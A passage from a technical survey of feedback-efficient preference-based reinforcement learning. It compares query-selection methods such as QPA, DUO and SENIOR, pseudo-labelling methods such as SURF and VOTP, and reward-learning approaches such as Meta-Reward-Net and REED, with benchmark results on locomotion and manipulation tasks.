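A second version of the algorithm collects trajectory pairs in batches and uses *optimal experimental design* to decide which to label. It favours pairs whose features differ in directions that earlier queries have not covered. After many pairs that differ only in speed, a pair that differs in posture is more informative than another that differs in speed. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a person could answer many questions in one sitting. In the worst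 case, no choice of queries can reduce the number of labels by more than a constant factor. On a simulated cart and pole, however, this version matched an agent trained on the true reward and needed far fewer labels than when every pair was labelled. The main experiment used only this task, and a program answered the queries.

Learning the reward everywhere takes more queries. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies small problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where the reward for an action may change between steps and the teacher never makes mistakes. A learner that fixes all its queries in advance needs at least $H \cdot SA(SA-1)/2$ queries in the worst case, because it has to compare every pair of state-action combinations at every step. A learner that adapts to the answers can sort the combinations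 instead, which takes on the order of $H \cdot SA\log_2(SA)$ queries. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the totals are 15,600 and roughly 4,300. With fewer queries, the error in the recovered reward can be arbitrarily large. The choice between IDRL's goal and this one therefore depends on whether anyone will reuse the reward elsewhere.

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, drop the linear features and assume only that rewards and dynamics are smooth in a precise sense. They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can shrink the agent's average loss towards zero with one comparison per episode. The guaranteed rate can be very slow. When their smoothness parameter is 2, the bound on the average loss falls with the twelfth root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many episodes.

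These guarantees give almost no numerical information about PEBBLE or its relatives. A reward network with 100,000 weights has no short list of known features, and using the number of weights as $d$ would make $d^3$ equal to $10^{15}$. PEBBLE's 50-step clips can differ by up to 100 in total reward, which would put $\kappa$ above $10^{43}$. The guarantees also assume an algorithm that always finds a near-optimal policy, and SAC, which trains on a reward that is still changing, doesn't meet that assumption. Similarly, OPRIDE's theorem covers a version that tracks every reward function consistent with the answers, but the version that Yang and colleagues tested uses a small ensemble.

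## Choosing comparisons that match the agent's current behaviour

A label can improve the reward model and still barely help the agent. Suppose a Walker has trained for 200,000 steps and now shuffles along on its feet, but the replay buffer still holds clips of it rolling on the ground in its first minutes. If the reward models disagree about whether rolling on the back is better than rolling on the side, a method that selects by disagreement may send that pair to the teacher. The teacher's answer corrects the reward model, but the Walker no longer rolls, so the correction hardly affects its next policy update.

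Christiano and colleagues produced an extreme case in 2017 by collecting all the labels before training, so every label described the behaviour of an untrained agent. They used as many labels as in their full method, so only the behaviour being labelled differed. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part behaved strangely. In Pong, for example, they kept a rally going forever instead of trying to score. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the change in the states an agent visits as it learns.

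Their full method mostly avoids this, because an on-policy algorithm keeps producing new behaviour and the clips are drawn from that behaviour. PEBBLE saves steps by keeping old experience, but it also picks its queries from that experience, which brings back a milder form of the problem. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why selecting by disagreement often does little better than random choice. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise consider it wasteful to improve the reward in regions the current policy may never visit.

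### Why accuracy matters most where the agent goes

Hu and colleagues first showed the mismatch in a toy problem. An agent on a square had to travel from one point to another in steps of limited size, and it learned from eight queries about five-step clips. Selecting clips at random or by disagreement mostly produced clips from places outside the current policy's range. An agent that asked only about its recent movements did much better. On Walker and Cheetah, they calculated the probability the current policy gives to the actions in each queried clip. This probability was low for PEBBLE's queries and much higher for queries from recent behaviour.

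They also give a bound on the error in the agent's value estimates:

$$\lVert Q_r^\pi - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The left side is the average gap between the true value of the current policy $\pi$ and the critic's estimate, over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the learned reward over the same states and actions, and $\alpha$ is the error the critic adds when it estimates values from that reward. The first term has the same form as the bound from *RIME*, but it counts reward errors only where the agent goes, so errors about rolling on the ground don't matter if the Walker never rolls.

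This only partly supports local queries, because the bound applies to the value of the agent's current behaviour. To improve, the agent has to compare its current actions with others it rarely takes, and the bound gives no guarantee about those.

### QPA: asking about the last few episodes

QPA (query-policy alignment), which Hu and colleagues built on PEBBLE, picks its queries at random from the most recent episodes. In their experiments, QPA chooses from the last 10 episodes on most tasks, while PEBBLE chooses from the last 100. A DMControl episode lasts 1,000 steps and Walker's feedback sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so QPA's Walker clips come from the second half of the interval since the last session. QPA doesn't measure disagreement between reward models, so it needs only one.

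QPA also changes how the agent trains. SAC updates its networks on steps from the whole buffer, so an accurate reward for recent behaviour helps little if few of those steps are recent. After 200,000 steps, the last 10,000 make up 5 per cent of the buffer and about 5 per cent of each ordinary batch. Until the last label, QPA takes half of each batch from the recent episodes and half from the whole buffer, which raises the share of those 10,000 steps to about 52 per cent. It also cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair and gives them the same label, a version of SURF's temporal cropping.

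The table shows final scores from Hu and colleagues, averaged over five runs with a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes. Scores are true returns for the first six tasks and success rates in per cent for the last three.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
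| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock a door | 2,000 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA has the highest average of the three methods on every task, but its lead over PEBBLE is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on the two Walker tasks. On the door-unlocking task, the lead is 6 points and the standard deviation is 38 for each method. The benefit also depends on the query budget. On Walker's walking task, QPA leads PEBBLE by 467 points with 60 queries and by 292 with 150. On the Humanoid, a simulated body with 21 controls, halving the budget to 5,000 queries left all three methods below 80 points, so choosing queries better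 couldn't make up for a budget that was far too small.

These scores don't show how much the query rule contributes, since QPA also changes the replay and the labels. Hu and colleagues separately added only the query rule to PEBBLE on the two Walker tasks and Cheetah. It improved performance considerably on all three, which is the best evidence for the mismatch argument. When they added QPA's parts step by step, the query rule helped, but full performance also required the changed replay. The PEBBLE test covered only the tasks with the smallest budgets, so it doesn't fully support their claim that the mismatch is the key factor behind wasted labels.

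The researchers also trained a Cheetah on 100 labels from two people, who could skip pairs they found hard to judge. QPA again learned more from the labels than PEBBLE. The agent trained on human answers ran more naturally than the one trained on the program's answers, and the latter sometimes rolled over. The program judged by the task's true reward, which counts only forward speed, so it ranked a Cheetah that slid along lying down above one that stood still.

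### DUO: combining three criteria

Recency is only a rough guide to whether a clip matches the agent's current behaviour, because an agent can return to a gait it used long ago. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how probable each stored trajectory is under the current policy. The name stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, the three properties the method uses to narrow down the buffer.

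1. **On-policy.** Each trajectory $\tau$ gets the score $O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is higher when the current policy would be more likely to take the same actions. The system subtracts the buffer's average score, divides by the standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. It then draws trajectories in proportion to the result. If the average is 2,000 and the standard deviation 500, a trajectory with a score of 3,000 is twice as likely to come up as one with 2,500, and one with 1,900 never does. The system cuts random clips from the chosen trajectories and pairs them.
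2. **Uncertain.** It discards every pair on which all three reward models favour the same clip. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and the lowest predicted probability, so predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 score 0.8.
3. **Diverse.** For each remaining pair, it lists the difference in predicted reward at every step, which gives 50 numbers for 50-step clips. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists, and the teacher sees the pair closest to the centre of each group. The data determine the number of groups, so some sessions have fewer queries than others.

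The uncertainty rule differs little from ordinary disagreement, but it would reject the pair with predictions of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.15 that information gain favoured in the previous section. The clustering depends on the reward model, which has learned almost nothing in the first session, so the groups probably reflect little more than its random starting weights. Later the groups should help, because many different-looking failures get similar rewards, and one question can cover them all.

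Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and QPA, with five runs per task and a scripted teacher. They allowed 200 queries on Walker and Cheetah, 1,000 on Quadruped, and between 400 and 10,000 on four Meta-World tasks. DUO learned best on Quadruped and most of the other tasks, and on Quadruped it came close to SAC trained on the true reward. It was slightly behind QPA on Cheetah. When the teacher made random mistakes, QPA was also slightly ahead on Quadruped and Walker. On the door-opening task, all methods reached similar final performance, but DUO used only about 2,760 queries while the others used nearly their whole budget. Removing any of DUO's three criteria lowered performance.

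Part of DUO's advantage comes from its schedule. It often asks for fewer comparisons per session, so the same budget lasts longer and covers more of the agent's development. Feng and colleagues tested this on Quadruped by stretching the other methods' schedules to match DUO's. Every method improved but DUO still led, which suggests that both the schedule and the choice of queries matter.

Their human test is too small to show much. One person, who already knew the task, answered 150 queries for each of two Quadruped agents learning to wave a hind leg. The DUO agent succeeded in all ten trials, while the PEBBLE agent could barely stand. But ten trials of one trained agent don't show how often training succeeds, and Lee and colleagues had taught a similar wave using PEBBLE with 200 queries.

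### SENIOR: pairs with visible movement

A clip can match the current policy perfectly and still show a robot arm hanging motionless above the table. Reward models may well disagree about two such clips, but a person would have little to compare. *SENIOR* therefore selects pairs by how the arm's gripper moves, without using the reward model.

The method begins with random pairs from the replay buffer. For each clip it estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster. An arm that stays in one place has a high density, and one that moves a long way has a low density. The motion score of a pair is one divided by the total density of its two clips, and the method keeps the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest scores. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, to get the main direction of movement in each clip. The pairs with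 the lowest similarity between the two directions go to the teacher:

$$d = v^0 \cdot v^1$$

where $v^0$ and $v^1$ are the directions, each of length 1. As written, the formula has a flaw. Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which way the arm moved along it, so $v^1$ and $-v^1$ are equally valid. Two clips of the same movement could therefore get $d = -1$, the lowest possible value, and count as maximally different. An implementation can avoid this by pointing each direction the way the gripper travelled.

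The *SENIOR* experiments used six Meta-World tasks, with 250 queries on four of them and 1,000 on the other two. After a million steps, PEBBLE averaged a 53 per cent success rate over five runs. Adding SENIOR raised PEBBLE's rate to 86 per cent and Meta-Reward-Net's from 54 to 97 per cent. SENIOR also includes an exploration bonus (described in the section on RUNE), so the gain can't all be attributed to the query rule. Without the bonus, the method still did better than Meta-Reward-Net. The query rule accounted for most of the gain on locking a door, and the bonus for most of it on pressing a handle.

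SENIOR is meant to make comparisons easier for people, but a program answered all the queries, so the gains must have another cause. Clips with a lot of movement probably contain more of the task, such as a gripper reaching the handle, so their labels carry more information about the reward. That extra information would help with human teachers too, and easier questions might add to the gains. The rule would work badly in tasks where holding still is correct, because the motion score filters out those clips.

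The same experiments also tested QPA independently, and it did no better than PEBBLE on average, with both at a 53 per cent success rate. QPA did better on pressing a handle (80 per cent against 42) and worse on closing a window (26 against 60) and unlocking a door (28 against 52). Recent behaviour may be a poor source of queries in manipulation tasks. If an arm touches the window handle once by luck and then fails to find it again, the clip of that success is valuable, but QPA drops it once enough newer episodes have arrived.

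### What local queries leave wrong

Queries drawn from the agent's recent behaviour correct a reward model that overrates something the agent can reach. The agent moves towards that behaviour, the next queries show it, and the teacher's answers lower its reward. If the model underrates a behaviour, the agent stays away from it, so it never appears in recent clips and the teacher's answers can't correct the mistake. A Walker that has learned a decent shuffle could therefore miss proper strides for the rest of the run.

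Hu and colleagues found that QPA performed worse when it drew 20 or 50 per cent of its queries from the whole replay buffer, and they conclude that labels should be used for local guidance, near the agent's current behaviour. The replay buffer contains only what the agent has already done, mostly when it was less skilled. The result is therefore good evidence against asking about old behaviour, but the experiment didn't test the value of labels on better behaviour. A method would have to produce that behaviour first, as Lindner and colleagues do with their candidate policies. QPA relies on SAC's bonus for varied actions to do this, and it performed worse when Hu and colleagues removed the bonus.

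A reward model that is accurate only near the current policy also needs a steady supply of labels. On Quadruped, QPA at first learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ran out. When Hu and colleagues provided more labels and spread them over the whole run, QPA often kept its lead and scored higher on the running task. They suggest the learned reward contains longer-term information. QPA's changed replay may also explain part of the lead, because the SAC agent used ordinary batches. Either way, a designer who uses local queries should save some of the label budget for late in training.

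In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) present PoLiCER, which also favours clips that the current policy would be likely to produce. They find that this alone gives guidance that is too local. The model overfits the early labels, and the critic then overestimates values. This makes sense because early labels compare only a narrow range of clumsy behaviour, so the learned reward is unreliable outside that range, and the actor is drawn to whatever it overrates.

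PoLiCER counters this by resetting both the reward model and the Q-function that learned from it, using the Q-function's outputs to decide when. The Q-function needs a reset because relabelling corrects only the stored rewards. Resetting the reward model makes sense because the labels are kept, so a new network can learn from early and late answers together instead of starting from a fit to the early ones. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently beat earlier methods on locomotion and manipulation tasks.

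Local queries can't be the only cause of overestimation, though. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, a 2025 paper, found it in methods that select queries by uncertainty, and they reduced it without resets, using softened labels and a cautious value estimate as in their 2024 paper. If a softened label gives the losing clip a small probability $\epsilon$ of being the better one, the loss for that pair is lowest when the gap between the two clips' total rewards is

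$$\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss doesn't reward widening the gap beyond 2.2. Over six tasks with 100 to 4,000 labels, STAR reached 94 per cent of the score of SAC trained on the true reward, against 53 per cent for PEBBLE and 70 per cent for Meta-Reward-Net. STAR doesn't change how queries are chosen, so a designer could combine it with local queries, although Bai and colleagues didn't test that.

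*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that sends the agent into poorly covered regions close to the current policy, then mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories in the queries. This seems a sensible compromise, because a policy usually changes gradually, so the next updates are likely to take the agent just beyond its current behaviour.

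## SURF and other ways to learn without new answers

The teacher judges only a small part of what the agent does, however carefully a method picks its queries. A budget of 100 queries on Walker covers at most 10,000 steps, about as many as the agent takes before the first query. The rest of the replay buffer has no labels, but it contains clips that resemble the labelled ones and a record of how the body responds to each action. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses this unlabelled data by having the reward model label some of the remaining pairs itself, a technique from image recognition called *pseudo-labelling*.

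### Labels from the reward model

SURF keeps PEBBLE's loop and changes only how the reward model trains. With a budget of 100 queries on Walker, the teacher answers ten queries in each session, and SURF draws another 1,000 random unlabelled pairs from the buffer. When the budget is 1,000 queries or more, it draws ten unlabelled pairs per query instead of 100. Each training step of the reward model has five parts.

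1. The system takes a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones.
2. For each unlabelled pair, the preference predictor computes the probability that the teacher would prefer each clip. The clip with the higher probability, $\hat P_{\max}$, becomes the winner, and this is the pseudo-label.
3. The system drops every unlabelled pair whose $\hat P_{\max}$ doesn't exceed a threshold $\tau$.
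4. It trims all the remaining clips at random, as described below.
5. The reward model makes one update on the combined loss.

Write $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss on one pair, $\mu_1$ for the teacher's label and $\hat\mu_1$ for the pseudo-label. The combined loss is the average over the batch of

$$\ell(\sigma^1_l,\sigma^2_l,\mu_1) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\hat P_{\max} > \tau]\;\ell(\sigma^1_u,\sigma^2_u,\hat\mu_1)$$

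where the subscripts $l$ and $u$ mark labelled and unlabelled pairs, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. They used a threshold of 0.999 for Cheetah, opening a window and sweeping an object into a target, and 0.99 for the other tasks.

The predictor depends only on the gap between two total rewards, so the threshold sets a minimum gap. A probability of 0.99 needs a gap of $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6, and 0.999 needs about 6.9. Over 50 steps, these gaps average 0.09 and 0.14 per step, respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1. Gaps of this size aren't very hard to reach once the learned rewards have spread out over their range.

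SURF sends the teacher pairs on which the reward ensemble disagrees, and uses the reward model to label pairs whose answer it already predicts confidently. It is puzzling that these pseudo-labels teach the model anything, because they barely change its rewards. When the model gives the labeled answer a probability of 0.99, the gradient on each step's reward has a magnitude of only 0.01, compared with 0.33 in the earlier worked example.

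Trimming partly explains why pseudo-labels help. SURF computes the pseudo-label on the full clips and the loss on the trimmed ones, so if trimming shrinks the gap from 4.6 to 3, the push rises to about 0.05. But pseudo-labels also helped in a test without trimming. Park and colleagues describe the effect as forcing the predictor towards confident answers on unlabelled clips. SURF's optimiser, Adam, probably matters too. Once the reward model fits its few real labels, their pushes also become tiny. Adam divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so many small pushes in a consistent direction can still change the network.

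### One answer for many clips

The trimming in step 4 is SURF's other contribution, *temporal cropping*. It assumes that a teacher who prefers one clip to another would usually still prefer it if both were slightly shorter or started slightly later. For each pair of 60-step clips, the system picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a stretch of that length from a random place in each clip, and keeps the original answer. The two stretches must be equally long because the predictor compares totals, and a longer clip could have a higher total just by having more steps.

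A single answer yields 1,441 different trimmed pairs this way, although they overlap heavily. The reward model has to score the preferred clip higher wherever the cuts fall, so it can't fit the label by putting all the reward on one arbitrary step near the end.

Cropping can mislabel a clip when a step near the end decided the teacher's answer. Suppose a Walker strides well for 57 steps and falls at step 58, and the teacher prefers the other clip because of the fall. About 70 per cent of the cropped versions leave out the fall but keep the label "worse", so training on them lowers the reward for 45 to 55 steps of good walking. The same can happen in manipulation, where a gripper may reach the handle only in the last few steps. Walker is close to the best case for cropping, because one stretch of a steady gait looks much like the next.

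Park and colleagues tested different amounts of cropping on Walker, with up to 20 steps of variation either way. Cropping improved PEBBLE at every setting, but 20 steps helped slightly less than 10. They also tried altering the states instead. Multiplying each state by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise made performance worse. Combining either method with cropping did no better than cropping alone.

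### What SURF gained

The main experiments ran SURF on top of PEBBLE with a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes, five runs per task. They covered six Meta-World manipulation tasks, with budgets from 400 to 10,000 queries, and three locomotion tasks, with 100 or 1,000. SURF beat PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks, and on four it matched SAC trained on the true reward. On the window-opening task, SURF matched SAC with 400 queries, while PEBBLE with the same budget was far behind. The same task took 2,500 queries in the original PEBBLE experiments, about six times as many, but this comparison is rough because the runs come from different papers.

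SURF also learned faster than PEBBLE on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, 100 queries would take a person a few minutes and 1,000 would take about an hour, although Park and colleagues say that these budgets take only a few minutes. Later re-runs by other groups found smaller gains, and Liu and colleagues saw almost none on these three bodies.

To separate the effects of pseudo-labels and cropping, Park and colleagues added them to PEBBLE one at a time and then together on Walker with 100 queries. Pseudo-labels alone greatly improved both learning speed and final return. Cropping helped with or without them, and the two together did best. The same pattern held for opening a window with 400 queries and for hammering with 10,000. On Walker, the gain over PEBBLE was larger with 50 or 100 queries than with 200 or 400, which makes sense because a reward model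 with enough real labels needs artificial ones less.

SURF's performance on Walker changed little between thresholds of 0.97 and 0.999 but dropped at 0.95, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9. It was more sensitive to the weight $\lambda$, and Park and colleagues expect that tuning it for each task would help further. This would be hard with only a human teacher, because comparing settings means training several agents and judging each one.

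SURF was also tested on agents that learn from small colour images instead of joint positions. On Walker, 200 queries were enough to match an agent trained on the true reward. The settings had to be more cautious, with one unlabelled pair per labelled pair and, on two of the three tasks, less trimming and a pseudo-label weight of 0.1. Pseudo-labels may be less reliable when the reward model has to learn from pixels.

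### When a confident reward model is wrong

Pseudo-labelling can reinforce a reward model's mistakes, which researchers call *confirmation bias*. SURF makes such mistakes harder to correct because it sends the teacher pairs on which the reward models disagree and pseudo-labels pairs they predict confidently. Suppose that in the first ten labels on Walker, every winning clip happens to show the torso leaning forward. All three reward models may then score leaning more than 4.6 above standing upright. Because they agree, the system is unlikely to send the pair to the teacher. The gap also passes the threshold for pseudo-labelling, so the pair gets a wrong label that trains the models further towards leaning.

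SURF limits the damage from wrong pseudo-labels by recomputing them at every training step, so each one lasts only as long as the error behind it. A real label that contradicts a confident prediction also pushes the reward model about a hundred times as hard as the pseudo-label does. The danger is in the parts of the state space that have no real labels. Even there, an agent that keeps acting may expose the error, because if it follows the reward and leans until it falls, the next labeling session will probably include clips of falling.

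SURF's 99 per cent confidence threshold also gives less protection than it suggests, because further training can raise the confidence whether or not the prediction is right. A scripted teacher's labels keep favouring larger gaps between the two clips' predicted total rewards, and doubling a gap from 2.5 to 5 raises the confidence from 0.92 to 0.993. If the predictor assumes that the teacher answers at random 10 per cent of the time, as in 2017, its probability can never exceed 0.95, so no pair would pass the threshold. A designer who wants both the threshold and this allowance for mistakes would have to lower the threshold or apply it to the probability before that allowance.

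Bai and colleagues found a related problem in the critic. On Cheetah, SURF's value estimates were 32 per cent too high, compared with 25 per cent for Meta-Reward-Net and 7 per cent for their own method, STAR. This measurement doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-labels, because unreliable rewards also inflate the critic's estimates in other methods.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from offline learning. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each method only ten labels and a fixed dataset, with five runs per dataset, in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The scores below are normalised returns for Hopper and Walker, where 100 is roughly an expert's score, and percentage success rates for the manipulation tasks. VOTP is their own method.

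| Dataset | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium replay | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium replay | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 | 109.9 |
| Open a door | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Open a drawer | 36.0 | 57.6 | 71.2 | 83.2 |
| Slide a plate | 15.2 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
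| Sweep into a target | 36.0 | 40.8 | 57.6 | 65.6 |

SURF doubled the score on one Walker dataset and on opening a door, but on both Hopper datasets it did worse than using the ten labels alone. Luu and colleagues think inaccurate pseudo-labels and confirmation bias probably caused this. That fits the argument above, because an offline agent never produces new clips that could expose the error. Ten labels are also far fewer than SURF was designed for. On the Hopper replay data, the labels came from people because scripted labels had not worked for any method, and their mistakes could be especially misleading in such a small set.

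VOTP gets its pseudo-labels from a source other than the reward model. A network trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activity turns each clip into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar-looking behaviour. The method then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones by *optimal transport*, which matches two whole sets so that the total distance between matched clips is as small as possible. Suppose the teacher preferred clip A to clip B, and the matching puts 80 per cent of clip X's weight on A and 20 per cent on B, while clip Y has the reverse. The evidence that X beats Y is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, the evidence for the opposite is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and the difference is a score of 0.6 in favour of X. A perfect match would score 1. With several labelled pairs, the method adds up the evidence from all of them. It keeps only pseudo-labels whose score passes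 a threshold.

Errors in the reward model can't feed back into these labels, because the video network doesn't change. The network could still misjudge movements that look alike on video but differ in quality, and Luu and colleagues warn that its biases may pass into the policy. They also tried the method on a physical robot arm with a human teacher. With five labels, success at lifting a banana rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and with ten labels, success at opening a drawer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Each figure comes from ten attempts, so these results are only a promising sign. Among the recent methods for learning from unlabelled clips, VOTP has the broadest evidence, but all of it concerns fixed datasets.

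Other methods still take pseudo-labels from the reward model but filter them more strictly. *LEASE* (2024), another offline method, requires low uncertainty as well as high confidence, which catches cases where one ensemble member strongly favors the first clip and another favors the second just as strongly. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), which trains language models, relies mostly on real labels early on, while the learned rewards for good and bad responses still overlap. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns individual users' preferences, measures confidence against real labels only and restarts the reward model from random weights before each new round of pseudo-labels. The restart should help most against confirmation bias, since the new network doesn't inherit the old one's confidence.

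### Tuning the reward through the critic

Meta-Reward-Net, Liu and colleagues' method introduced in the section on PEBBLE, tunes the reward model by how well the critic predicts the teacher's answers. This also adjusts the rewards for steps that no teacher has judged, so the method is an alternative to pseudo-labels.

Let $\theta$ be the critic's weights, $\hat\theta$ the weights of a copy after one trial update with learning rate $\alpha$, and $L_Q$ the copy's cross-entropy loss on the real labels. For one stored step, the effect of its reward on that loss is

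$$\frac{\partial L_Q}{\partial \hat r(s,a)} = 2\alpha\;\nabla_{\hat\theta} L_Q \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

A higher reward for the step moves the critic's weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$, which raises $Q(s,a)$. If that movement also makes the critic predict the teacher's answers better, the product is negative, and training raises the reward. For example, a push-off that appears in no labelled clip can gain reward because raising its value also raises the value of similar steps at the start of clips the teacher preferred. Liu and colleagues made the critic-based adjustment every 1,000 steps on Walker and as rarely as every 10,000 steps on door opening.

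The Meta-Reward-Net experiments used the same nine tasks as SURF, with ten runs each and smaller query budgets on several tasks, including 100 queries for opening a window. With so few labels, Meta-Reward-Net performed much better than SURF, though still worse than SAC trained on the true reward. When the budget rose from 100 to 2,000 queries on Walker and on opening a door, the gaps between Meta-Reward-Net, SURF and PEBBLE narrowed, just as SURF's advantage over PEBBLE had shrunk with more labels.

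Liu and colleagues attribute their method's gain to a more accurate critic, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. On Walker, the critic's mean squared error was 0.10, against 0.12 for PEBBLE and 0.11 for SURF, but PEBBLE's and SURF's errors each had a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs. On a door-opening task, it was 0.48 against 0.52, again a small difference relative to the spread. The method also requires choosing how often to adjust the reward on each task.

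A more basic worry is that the critic reflects the current policy, so the policy gains some influence over the reward that is supposed to judge it. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) raises this and says it needs further study. If the policy had settled on shuffling, the critic would value shuffling, and the adjustment could then favour rewards that suit that behaviour. The real labels work against this as long as some compare shuffling with something better.

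### Learning what actions do

REED, a method from Metcalf and colleagues, uses the unlabelled steps without guessing the teacher's preferences. Each step in the buffer records a state, an action and the state that followed, and REED trains part of the reward model to predict the outcome of the action. The idea is that people judge results, so a reward model should treat two actions alike if they lead to the same result. For example, if a Walker can keep its balance by either shifting a hip or bending a knee, a label that favours one should also raise the reward of the other.

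REED splits the reward model into a shared part, which turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and two small outputs computed from that list. One output, a single linear layer, predicts a learned encoding of the next state. The other, also a single layer, predicts the reward. Because the outputs are so simple, most of the computation has to happen in the shared part, and the reward output can use what that part learns about outcomes. Before each feedback session, the shared part trains on every step in the buffer. On these tasks, the buffer holds about 9,000 steps even before the first question. The system then picks its queries, and the reward output trains on the teacher's answers.

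Metcalf and colleagues tested two versions of the prediction task. In the *distillation* version, the prediction only has to be close to the actual next state. In the *contrastive* version, it has to pick out the actual next state from others in the batch. The table gives return normalised against SAC, averaged over all of training and over ten runs with a scripted teacher that never errs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
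|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah, run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Press a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Sweep into a target | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |
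| Sweep into a target | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 |

According to the abstract, REED with 50 labels performs as well as earlier methods with 500. In the table, the distillation version does so on Quadruped and comes close on Walker, but on Cheetah the better version reaches 0.70 against PEBBLE's 0.86. The abstract also gives REED 83 per cent of the true-reward return on Quadruped with 50 labels, but REED's best figure there in the table is 65 per cent, and the 0.83 is Meta-Reward-Net's. Even so, REED trebled PEBBLE's return on Walker with 50 labels, and the contrastive version beat SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on average over all ten rows.

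The collapse on Meta-World happens because a robot arm moves slowly, so consecutive states look almost the same. The distillation version can make near-perfect predictions by giving every state the same numbers, but the reward model then can't tell states apart. The contrastive version can't do this, because it couldn't pick out the right state if they all had the same numbers. Its gains on these tasks were still smaller than on the walking bodies, which Metcalf and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in the buffer.

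The REED paper also tested whether any extra training task would have worked as well. For agents that learn from images, it replaced the prediction of outcomes with a task based on altered versions of the same image. On Walker, this task helped a great deal with 1,000 labels but made no real difference with 50 (5.6 per cent of the true-reward return, against 5.5 for PEBBLE). REED beat both at every label budget, so learning to predict outcomes seems to be what helps when labels are scarce.

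Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use learned dynamics more directly. They train a dynamics model and a reward model together from scratch, and a planner tries out sequences of actions in the dynamics model before the robot moves. On Meta-World, this method needed fewer steps on average than methods without a dynamics model.

### Earlier tasks and ranked lists

Labels from earlier tasks can also reduce the number needed for a new one. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses *model-agnostic meta-learning* to train a reward model on comparisons from a family of earlier tasks. This procedure looks for starting weights from which a few updates on a new task's labels give good predictions. The earlier tasks must already have labels and must resemble the new one. The approach is therefore better suited to teaching a robot many related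 manipulation skills than to teaching it a single backflip.

A teacher can also compare more than two clips at a time. Palan, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, showed that a full ranking gives more information than a choice of the best. With 25 queries on a driving task and a lunar lander, ranking three options did as well as picking the best of five. The ranking settles three pairs rather than four, but the person watches three clips instead of five. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to a teacher that is a vision-language model, for which an older method makes two model calls per comparison.

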